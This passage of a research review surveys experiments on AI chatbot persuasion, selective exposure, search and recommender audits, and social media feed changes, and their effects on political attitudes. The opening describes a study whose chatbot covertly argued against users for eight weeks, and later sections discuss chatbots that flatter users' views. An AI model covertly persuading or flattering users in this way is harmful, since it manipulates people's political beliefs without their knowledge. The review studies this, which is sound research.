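In all these experiments, researchers arranged the political conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to normal life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third also had an unmodified chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

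Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because people don't have to sit through a chatbot's arguments.

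The difference probably has more to do with how much argument people heard than with secrecy. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up can't persuade someone who never mentions it. If only one participant in ten had discussed the policy, an average effect of 0.034 would mean an effect of 0.34 on those people, about the same as in the open conversation. The true share may well be higher, which would make the effect on each of them smaller.

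Openness by itself seems to make persuasion harder. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that argued about 60 British policy issues. Some participants first saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them and its exact instructions. The estimated effect of the card was to reduce persuasion on every issue, by at least 2 points, while a simpler label did little. (The statistical method pulls the estimates for individual issues toward their average, so the consistency is less remarkable than it sounds.)

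The covert chatbot also argued against its users, whereas silent tailoring usually means leaning toward them. If opposing arguments move people more than supportive ones, eight weeks of covert agreement would probably change policy opinions even less. But the researchers' point about force applies less well to agreement, because people choose agreeable chatbots and may go back to them. A person could also become more certain without changing her position, as the stocker might if she already wanted $15.

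### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from their choice of comparison. Suppose that agreement makes people 1 point more extreme and opposition makes them 3 points less extreme. A study that compares agreement with opposition will find a gap of 4 points, while one that compares agreement with a chat about pets will find a gap of 1. Cheng and colleagues' large effects come from comparing agreement with opposition. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with no chatbot, which is the better test of whether using one makes people more extreme.

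Whether an agreeable chatbot mentions anything on the other side also matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's did, whereas Rathje and colleagues told theirs to affirm the participant's view, and the subject was gun control, which is familiar to most people.

The experiments on partisan chatbots are harder to reconcile. Chatbots that disagreed with participants did not change their policy views in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but moderated them in Hruschka and Appel's. Kim and colleagues had participants write out and approve a statement of their position before the chat, which may have committed them to it. Their chatbots were also assigned a party and a stance to represent, while Hruschka and Appel's were assigned to argue against the participant and may have offered more evidence. No experiment here varied these features separately, so neither explanation has direct support.

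Whether people know they are talking to an AI matters in some experiments but not in others, possibly because the formats differ. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening with an AI that always argued against them, though some believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought an AI couldn't change its mind, and the AI persuaded them more. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether a reply was labelled as coming from an AI, participants only read the reply, so they had no chance to argue back.

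Other differences could depend on when people were measured. Most of these experiments measured them within minutes. Kim and colleagues and Lira Luttges and colleagues found warmer feelings that had largely gone when they checked again, but lower confidence lasted up to 21 days in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*. Perhaps people remember an argument longer than they stay fond of whoever made it, though Kim and colleagues' participants also lost their new belief that the other party was closer to them.

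## Whether people or algorithms narrow what people see

In most of the chatbot experiments, researchers decided which conversation each person would have. In ordinary life, the shelf stocker picks her own news and words her own questions. If she hears only one side of the minimum wage debate, the cause could be *demand* (what she chooses) or *supply* (what a system offers her). An assistant that stopped tailoring its answers would help little if she narrows her own reading, but a lot if she would read both sides and is offered only one. Most of the evidence comes from news sites, YouTube and Google, which researchers have studied for much longer than chatbots.

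### What people choose

*Selective exposure* is people's tendency to choose information that agrees with what they already think. In *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), Iyengar and Hahn randomly labelled news stories as coming from Fox News, CNN, NPR or the BBC, so the quality of the stories couldn't explain a preference for one label. Republicans preferred stories labelled Fox and avoided CNN and NPR. Democrats avoided Fox and split their attention between CNN and NPR. The pattern held even for stories about crime and travel, so people seem to have chosen sources they trusted as much as arguments they liked.

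Stroud (2010), in *Polarization and Partisan Selective Exposure*, used a large survey from the 2004 US presidential campaign and found evidence that like-minded media make people more polarized. She found more limited evidence that polarized people turn to like-minded media.

For *Echo Chambers Online?* (2009), Garrett tracked what 727 readers of two partisan news sites chose to read. They were modestly more likely to open a story if they expected it to support their opinions, but only marginally less likely to open one they expected to challenge them. Disagreeing with a story didn't make them stop reading it. If assistant users are similar, the stocker wants to see Dube's study but doesn't much mind also seeing the one by Clemens and colleagues, so an answer that leaves out the second study is more one-sided than she would have chosen.

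Software that records which sites people visit gives a better picture of their whole news diet than a survey, because people overstate how much news they follow, as *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* (2024) points out, and have trouble remembering where they saw it. Guess (2021), in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation*, found that most Americans of either party had fairly moderate online news diets. The two parties' diets overlapped by nearly 65 percent in 2015 and by about 50 percent in 2016, and a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of visits to slanted sites. According to *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022), about 4 percent of Americans had politically segregated news diets online, compared with 17 percent on television, where no algorithm picks the next program.

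These averages may make people look more open-minded about politics than they are. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* separated political from nonpolitical news in the browsing histories of more than 7,000 people in six democracies. People read much less political than nonpolitical news, but were more likely to get their political news from sources on their own side, especially in the United States.

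### Experiments that let some people choose

An experiment that makes everyone watch the same program can give a misleading picture of the program's effect if people normally choose what they watch. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013), Arceneaux and Johnson had some participants watch partisan cable news and let others switch to entertainment. The news had less effect on the group that could switch, largely because many of them watched entertainment instead.

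Suppose 30 percent of people would choose a partisan show over a cooking show. The partisan show moves their opinions by 1 point, because they have heard most of it before, and would move everyone else's by 5. An experiment that makes everyone watch it will find an average effect of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 points. That is nearly four times the effect on the people who choose to watch. It is almost thirteen times the show's average effect on the whole population, which is 0.3 points because 70 percent of people never watch. If the people who choose the show were instead the more easily persuaded group, the same experiment would understate the effect on them.

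A researcher can recover the right figure by adding a group that chooses freely and comparing it with a group assigned to watch the cooking show. People who prefer the cooking show watch it in either group, so they contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. The whole difference, 0.3 points, comes from the 30 percent who chose the partisan show. Dividing 0.3 points by 30 percent gives an effect of 1 point on each of them. This assumes that a show has the same effect whether people choose it or have to watch it.

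The division no longer works when there are two partisan shows, because the free-choice group then mixes both effects. In *Persuading the Enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) solved this by first asking participants what they would prefer to see. They then let some choose and assigned the rest at random, so they could estimate the effect separately for people with each preference. The free-choice group also showed how often people's choices differed from their stated preferences. Partisan media could polarize both their regular audience and people who normally avoid them, which is less reassuring than Arceneaux and Johnson's result. Media from the other side could also reduce the differences between audiences.

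The same problem affects the experiments in which Rathje and colleagues assigned people to agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. Participants preferred the agreeable ones on average, but people who would seek out such a chatbot may react to it differently from the average participant.

### How to audit YouTube

YouTube's *recommender*, the algorithm that selects and orders videos for each user, is a clear example of supply. Researchers usually audit it with *sock puppets*, automated accounts that pose as users. Each sock puppet watches videos with a particular slant to build a viewing history, and the researchers then record what the recommender shows it. Sock puppets have no tastes of their own, so differences in what they are recommended must come from the recommender or from chance, which auditors account for by running many of them.

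Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 sock puppets. Each watched 30 seconds of 100 videos from one of five categories, from very left to very right. To score a video, the researchers looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many well-known partisans those users followed:

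slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

R is the number of right-wing figures and L is the number of left-wing ones. If the people sharing a video followed 30 figures on the right and 10 on the left, its slant was (30 − 10)/(30 + 10), or +0.5.

The recommendations were tailored. The first video on the homepage was left or very left for 77 percent of the very-left sock puppets, and right or very right for 82 percent of the very-right ones. But the recommender still showed videos from the other side, and 16 percent of the very-left sock puppets had a right-leaning video in first place.

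Haroon and colleagues then had each account play the video that YouTube had lined up next, 20 times in a row. The share of very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts was about 70 percent higher than at the start after one step, then fell back to 37 percent higher by the end. The very-left accounts showed no such increase. The average slant of the videos hardly became more extreme, moving from +0.77 to +0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. Channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic never made up more than 2.5 percent of recommendations, although about a third of the accounts encountered at least one.

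### Bots that copy real people

A sock puppet can show what YouTube recommends, but not what a person would have watched without the recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) started from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. For their main experiment, they picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content and 32 from people who watched almost only centrist content.

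Four bots watched the first 60 videos in each real user's history, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always played the next video in line, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for people who had watched the most far-right content. A smaller test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

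In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage took even longer to change, but the sidebar did not.

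These results and those of Haroon and colleagues can both be right, because the two teams compared the recommendations with different things. Suppose 90 percent of the political videos a man picks for himself are far right, and 65 percent of those YouTube recommends to him are. An auditor who compares him with other users will find that YouTube recommends far more such videos to him than to them, while one who compares the recommendations with his own choices will find that they would moderate his viewing. Haroon and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Their very-right accounts watched only very-right videos in training, but 48 percent of the first eight homepage recommendations were very right.

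The real user's viewing also partly reflects YouTube's earlier recommendations. The people whose histories the bots copied had been using YouTube for years, and it had recommended some of the videos they watched. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' findings therefore suggest that following the recommender from now on would moderate what most heavy partisans watch, but they don't rule out that it helped form their tastes. The findings also apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. Neither study measured anyone's opinions, which takes an experiment on people.

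### What Google shows and what people click

Search engines allow a more direct comparison because researchers can record both the results people see and the ones they click. Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, recorded both for American volunteers around the 2018 and 2020 elections. Differences in the partisanship of the results were small and inconsistent, and partly reflected what people had searched for.

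People's choices differed more. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the news that strong Republicans read across the web was 0.10 further right than independents' in 2018 and 0.08 further right in 2020. The news that strong Democrats read was 0.10 further left than independents' in 2018 but only 0.03 further left in 2020. Even among people who searched for similar things, those on the right were more likely to click on right-leaning sources.

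Google may even broaden what people read. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that the visitors a news site received through Google were more politically mixed than those who arrived in other ways. The study observed ordinary browsing and was not an experiment, so the difference may arise because people use Google for different kinds of news.

Search results also depend on what people type, and their opinions affect that. After the 2020 presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" than "Biden won". *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on how people word searches, with 9,906 participants. When 768 of them wrote search terms on six subjects, including nuclear energy and crime rates, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned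 one way, usually toward what the person already believed. The correlations between beliefs and wording were weak, from 0.13 to 0.24. Few people seem to do this on purpose. In an experiment on food and health, only 8 percent said they had worded their search to confirm what they thought.

The wording of a search affected what people believed afterwards. Leung and Urminsky told some participants to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and the two groups' opinions then differed by 1.39 standard deviations. When other participants read ChatGPT's answers to the same phrases, the difference was 0.50, perhaps because ChatGPT also mentioned the other side. But on crime rates the difference was larger with ChatGPT than with Google, so neither tool consistently limits the effect of wording.

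But most people don't use such loaded phrases. In an experiment on caffeine, participants either wrote their own search terms or all used the same balanced one. Among those who wrote their own, a person who started 1 point more favorable to caffeine than someone else ended up 0.64 points more favorable, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. Biased wording therefore explained only a small part of why people's beliefs persisted.

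### Asking a chatbot instead of searching

People may word a question differently for a chatbot than for a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had 115 Americans research universal health care, sanctuary cities or student debt and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and the rest used a GPT-4 chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents per topic, so any extra one-sidedness had to begin with the user.

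The researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that opposed the user's existing opinion from the percentage that favored it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points for the search engine and 15 to 16 for the chatbots. People asked a chatbot about three and a half questions each, so the chatbot difference was roughly half a question per session. Adding links to sources had no effect.

Search engine users were selective later, when they chose which articles to open. Of the articles they opened that took a side, 58 percent matched their views. Chatbot users had no list of articles to choose from, so their preferences could show up only in their questions and in how long they spent reading each answer. Some of the apparent increase in selective exposure may therefore have come from users expressing their preferences through questions instead of clicks.

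The chatbots had no detectable effect on people's opinions or on how one-sided their essays were. But when participants later read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users showed a stronger preference than search engine users for the article they agreed with.

In a second experiment, Sharma, Liao and Xiao gave other participants a chatbot that leaned toward their opinion or against it. The difference between supporting and opposing questions was 43 points with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 16 with the neutral one. People's opinions also moved slightly further in the direction they already leaned, though the evidence for this was weak. The opposing chatbot did little to make people's questions more balanced. On average, participants noticed its bias but didn't rate the agreeable chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

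These experiments used a 2023 model and a few hundred people, and later research has had mixed results. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues had 194 people research debates, such as whether students should wear uniforms, with either a chatbot or a search engine. The two groups learned about the same number of new arguments (2.8 with the chatbot and 2.6 with the search engine) and were about equally likely to change their minds. Yu and colleagues didn't measure how one-sided the questions were, so their result is compatible with the 2024 study, which also found no difference in opinions. Their sample was also too small to detect a modest effect.

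Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026), in *Learning by Chatting?*, had people learn about nutrition for eight days with ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users began with a narrow question in 33 percent of their diary entries, compared with 4 percent for Google users. Only 35 of the 80 people invited finished the study, and it isn't a fully independent confirmation of the 2024 experiments, because Liao worked on both. A narrow question also isn't necessarily biased. Someone might reasonably give her height and weight and ask how much protein she needs. In politics, the sandwich shop owner might reasonably ask what a $17 minimum wage would do to his payroll, though the answer would tell him little about workers.

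The largest recent experiment suggests that AI answers can give people more information in common. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, randomly assigned 37,561 Washington Post readers to see ordinary search results or the same results with an AI answer above them. Readers who got AI answers received 69 percent more information on widely read topics and read about a broader range of topics.

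This gain depends on counting an answer as read whenever it appears on the screen. If we count only the articles people opened, the share who read about a widely read topic was 35 percent with AI answers and 37 percent without. The study also measured topics, not slant, so two people who read about the minimum wage would count as sharing information even if their answers favored opposite sides.

### When the answer is written for one person

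The YouTube and Google studies could compare what a system offered with what people chose because the videos and web pages existed before anyone asked for them. As Batista and Griffiths put it, a person's search strategy filters a body of information that is already there. A chatbot writes a new answer, and the user chooses what to ask rather than picking an answer from a list. If she asks how much a higher minimum wage would help people like her, and the answer is mostly about benefits, the chatbot may have tailored its answer to her politics or just answered her question.

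Auditors can separate these explanations for a single answer by swapping the memories. Suppose the shop owner asks how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. An auditor sends both his question and the stocker's to the assistant twice, once with each user's memory, and rates the slant of the four answers from −3 (left) to +3 (right). These ratings are invented:

| | Stocker's memory | Owner's memory |
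|---|---|---|
| Stocker's question | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Owner's question | +0.5 | +0.8 |

The answers the two users would actually receive are 1.8 points apart. Changing the question moves the rating by 1.5 points whichever memory the assistant has, and changing the memory moves it by 0.3. In this case, most of the difference comes from what the users asked. The Princeton audit of ChatGPT held the questions constant, so it measured only the effect of memory.

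In a longer conversation, the two causes become much harder to separate because each answer affects the next question. In Sharma, Liao and Xiao's second experiment, the agreeable chatbot led people to ask more one-sided questions. An auditor who saw only the transcripts could easily have blamed the users, although the researchers had assigned the chatbot's slant at random.

Memory extends this process from one day to the next. A participant in Mittal and colleagues' study asked ChatGPT a general question about nutrition and got a personalized guide, because ChatGPT had saved her details the day before. If the stocker asks a one-sided question on Monday, an assistant may save it as a sign of her views and give her a one-sided answer to a neutral question on Friday. She chose Monday's question, but she may not have meant it to affect Friday's answer.

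Counterfactual bots can't fully solve this problem. A bot can replay a person's YouTube history because the videos stay the same. But if it replays her questions to a different assistant, the first answer may be different, and her second question may no longer make sense. Researchers would have to assign real people to assistants with and without memory, then compare both the answers people receive and the questions they go on to ask.

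## What happened when people's feeds were changed

Several teams have changed what real people see on Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube and then surveyed their opinions, which the YouTube audits didn't measure. The largest experiments found no measurable effect on political attitudes, and most effects that the others found were small.

### A third less agreement on Facebook

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics ran experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) was the most direct test of the worry about filter bubbles, with 23,377 Facebook users.

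Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). A friend, page or group counted as like-minded if it or its audience was clearly on the user's side of the middle. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources, including holiday photos, further down the feeds of half the participants. The researchers included nonpolitical posts because political ones make up only about 7 percent of what a typical user sees.

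On a typical day, people with ordinary feeds saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. People with altered feeds saw 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources, so the like-minded share fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. The share from opposing sources rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent, and the share from politically neutral sources rose by more.

After the election, the researchers compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, and found no measurable difference on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. On the eighth measure, people with altered feeds judged the candidates slightly more along party lines (0.056 standard deviations), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as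 people who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand, and found none.

Participants with altered feeds were more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the change.

### Feeds without the ranking

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's ranking algorithms with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The three-month experiment included more than 20,000 users each on Facebook and Instagram.

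People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw 15 percent more political content and 69 percent more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. Their issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

A third experiment removed reshared posts from some people's feeds, also for three months. Princeton's school of public affairs reports that it covered 23,000 Facebook users and greatly reduced the political news they saw (Princeton SPIA, 2023). It didn't change their political attitudes or how polarized they were, but they ended up knowing less about the news.

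### The dispute over the comparison feed

Critics have questioned whether the people whose feeds were left unchanged saw what Facebook normally shows. From about the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to reduce the spread of untrustworthy election news, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these measures reduced misinformation in the standard feed and that Guess and colleagues failed to account for them.

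Suppose Facebook's algorithm normally shows a user ten misleading posts a week, the emergency version shows five, and a chronological feed shows eight. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm shows people fewer misleading posts than a chronological feed, when it normally shows them more. The finding about untrustworthy sources is therefore the most vulnerable to this criticism.

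The criticism also weakens the finding on attitudes, though less directly. Meta's measures began before both post-election surveys. If the ordinary algorithm polarizes people by spreading rumours of fraud, Guess and colleagues could have missed the effect, because they compared the chronological feed with a milder version of the algorithm. The criticism applies less to the study by Nyhan and colleagues, because Meta's algorithm ranked both groups' feeds.

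A temporary change to the feed doesn't undo the random assignment, so the results still show how the two feeds compared in late 2020. They are weaker evidence about how the feeds compare in normal times.

Meta's involvement is a separate concern. Courthouse News reports that the company funded the chronological-feed study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. It also reports that even the critics accept Meta had no right to approve the paper before publication. Nyhan and colleagues say the academics had the final say over the analysis, which they had registered in advance.

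### YouTube with the slant turned up

Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content, rather than increasing it, for ethical reasons. They acknowledge that adding it might polarize people more than removing it calms them. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, did make recommendations more one-sided, and one of their two subjects was the minimum wage. (The other was gun control.)

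Researchers built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations. Participants started with one video and then repeatedly chose from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. Some participants got recommendations that mostly took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others always got an equal mix of the two sides.

The 2023 version of the paper reports three experiments with 7,851 people. The version published in 2025 adds a fourth, bringing the total to nearly 9,000. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their policy opinions or their feelings about the parties.

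This is good evidence that a single session of one-sided recommendations does little, even when people choose the videos themselves. Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't rule out effects from years of viewing, or effects on a few especially susceptible people.

A longer experiment on YouTube itself also found no effect on attitudes. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, had 2,142 frequent users install a browser extension for a month. For two weeks, the extension secretly played balanced news videos in a background tab for some participants, so that YouTube would infer that they were interested in such videos. YouTube then recommended more news to them, from a wider range of political viewpoints, and they watched it. Their affective polarization and beliefs about true and false claims stayed the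 same. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which didn't change what they watched.

### Hearing from the other side

Two earlier experiments showed people more content from their political opponents, with different results. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to spend a month following a bot that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot moved slightly to the left, but this could have been chance.

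For *Social media, news consumption, and polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. News from the other side made people less negative about the opposing party but did not change their political opinions. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues put the improvement at about 1 point on the feeling thermometer.

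Bail's bot reposted politicians and campaigners, while Levy's participants got posts from news outlets, so tone may explain the difference in results. A Republican who reads a Democratic senator's attack on her party may well become more convinced of her own views. But the experiments also took place on different platforms and used different questions, and neither compared hostile opposing posts with civil ones.

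### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a change in political opinions. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

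Some participants had to switch feeds and others didn't, so the study was effectively two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic feed.

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Support for Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, was 4.7 percentage points higher than among people who stayed on the chronological feed. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable was 5.5 points higher, and the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 points lower. An index of all these attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

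Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by +0.017 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. The reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to +0.06, so a full reversal of −0.12 is very unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because of the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing if they went back to a chronological feed. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more conservative posts than those of people who had never switched.

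The two groups of users may also have been different. X's default was the algorithmic feed, so people on the chronological one had actively chosen it. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

This isn't a clean test of tailoring either, because X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everyone, including Democrats. An algorithm that favored each user's own side might have moved Democrats left and Republicans right, possibly without changing the average opinion.

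### Turning hostility up and down

Most of these experiments changed where posts came from, how they were ordered or which side they took. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead changed how hostile the posts were, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

A browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight attitudes. These included partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. On average, hostile posts made up about a tenth of the feed and a third of its political content.

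The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Participants used their feeds normally for three days, and then the extension altered some of those feeds for a week. It moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91 percent. For others, it added hostile posts that matched their own politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

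The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.1 points warmer than their control group did (95 percent interval, 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more rated them 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). Both intervals nearly include zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but it is more convincing that opposite treatments produced opposite results in two separate experiments. About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

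People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the calmer feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. The researchers didn't survey participants again, so it isn't clear how long the warmer feelings lasted.

### Six months on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition to design better algorithms. Stray and colleagues tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit, from about September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these five algorithms or to their usual feeds.

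Two of the algorithms reordered posts to favour qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults and outrage. The others added or substituted posts, such as reliable news or statements that contradict political stereotypes (for example, a well-known liberal expressing scepticism about immigration).

Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The index combined thermometer ratings with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points, but the interval runs from a reduction of 3.0 points to an increase of 0.1, so this reduction narrowly misses statistical significance.

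About half of the improvement seems to have come from people feeling cooler toward their own party, and the rest from feeling warmer toward the other. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. The algorithms had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

There are reasons to be cautious even about 0.027. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes, so they had several chances to find a significant result. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although the dropout rate was similar with and without the new algorithms. All five algorithms reduced polarization at least slightly, but the researchers compared them with the same control group, so an unusual control group could have made all five seem effective.

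However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Changing every feed a person sees might have a larger effect.

### What the null results can rule out

A result of "no effect" means that any effect was too small for the experiment to detect. The smallest effect an experiment can detect depends mostly on the number of participants. The table shows roughly how large an effect each experiment could have missed, and also converts it into points on the gap between the two parties' thermometer ratings. The conversion uses that gap's standard deviation of 35 points in Stray and colleagues' sample.

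| Experiment | Length of the change | Effect it could have missed (standard deviations) | In thermometer points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues, fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| Guess and colleagues, chronological feed | 3 months | 0.03 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues, slanted videos | One session | 0.08 | 3 |
| Yu, Haroon and colleagues, balanced news | 2 weeks | 0.10 | 3.5 |
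| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.04 | 1.5 |

Nyhan and colleagues calculated their own limits. They say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on the eight attitudes together, and the limit for affective polarization is about 0.10. The limit for Guess and colleagues comes from *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, an essay by Cunningham, an economist who used to work at Facebook and Twitter. The limit for Gauthier and colleagues follows from their reported p-value and covers both party loyalty and affective polarization. The other two limits are approximations based on the number of participants, assuming groups of equal size. They don't apply to results for a single party, which are based on fewer people, so larger effects could go undetected.

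Most of these experiments could therefore have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. The findings of "no effect" and of a small effect conflict less than their headlines suggest.

The Facebook result is a little stronger than the table implies. The 0.10 limit applies to Facebook users in general, and adjusting the sample to represent them adds uncertainty. Among the participants themselves, Nyhan and colleagues could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, or less than a point. Cutting like-minded content by a third probably affected those people less than Stray and colleagues' algorithms affected the participants in their study.

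### Whether hostility matters more than agreement

One explanation is that people grow colder toward opponents from reading hostile posts about them rather than posts they agree with. Cutting like-minded content would then do little unless it also cut hostility. On Facebook, it reduced uncivil posts only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, so removing nine-tenths of the hostile ones meant they saw roughly 15 fewer a day.

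The increased-hostility experiment also fits this explanation. It added posts that agreed with the reader's politics, as like-minded posts on Facebook generally would, but that were also hostile. People's feelings toward the other party did get colder.

Other results fit less well. The chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook without reducing affective polarization. This may be because software that detects incivility also flags posts that have nothing to do with politics, such as abuse of a football referee. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, promoting constructive posts reduced polarization by 0.015 standard deviations, and promoting them while also demoting outrage reduced it by 0.042. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. An algorithm that added reliable news without removing any hostile posts reduced polarization by about as much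 (0.044).

So hostility probably matters, but it doesn't seem to be the only factor. A better test would vary agreement and hostility separately on the same platform, with some people getting friendly posts from their own side and others getting hostile ones.

### Whether the damage was already done

Social media may have shaped people's opinions before the experiments began. Facebook users had years to choose friends, pages and groups, partly from its suggestions, and three months of different ranking wouldn't make them forget what they had read. Gauthier and colleagues' results support this idea, since switching the algorithm on changed opinions but switching it off did not change them back.

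A 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook reduced political polarization. People who leave a platform no longer see posts from the accounts they follow, which a chronological feed would still show them.

This explanation works better for opinions than for feelings about the other party. If the algorithm had already made X's users dislike the other party, switching it on for people who had been avoiding it should have increased affective polarization, but it didn't. However, some of those people may have used the algorithmic feed in earlier years.

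Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences in response by age and by time on Facebook, and found none. If early exposure has most of the effect, newer users should have responded more strongly. But probably few participants were new to Facebook, and the researchers call for experiments on people who have just joined.

### Whether the effects are slow

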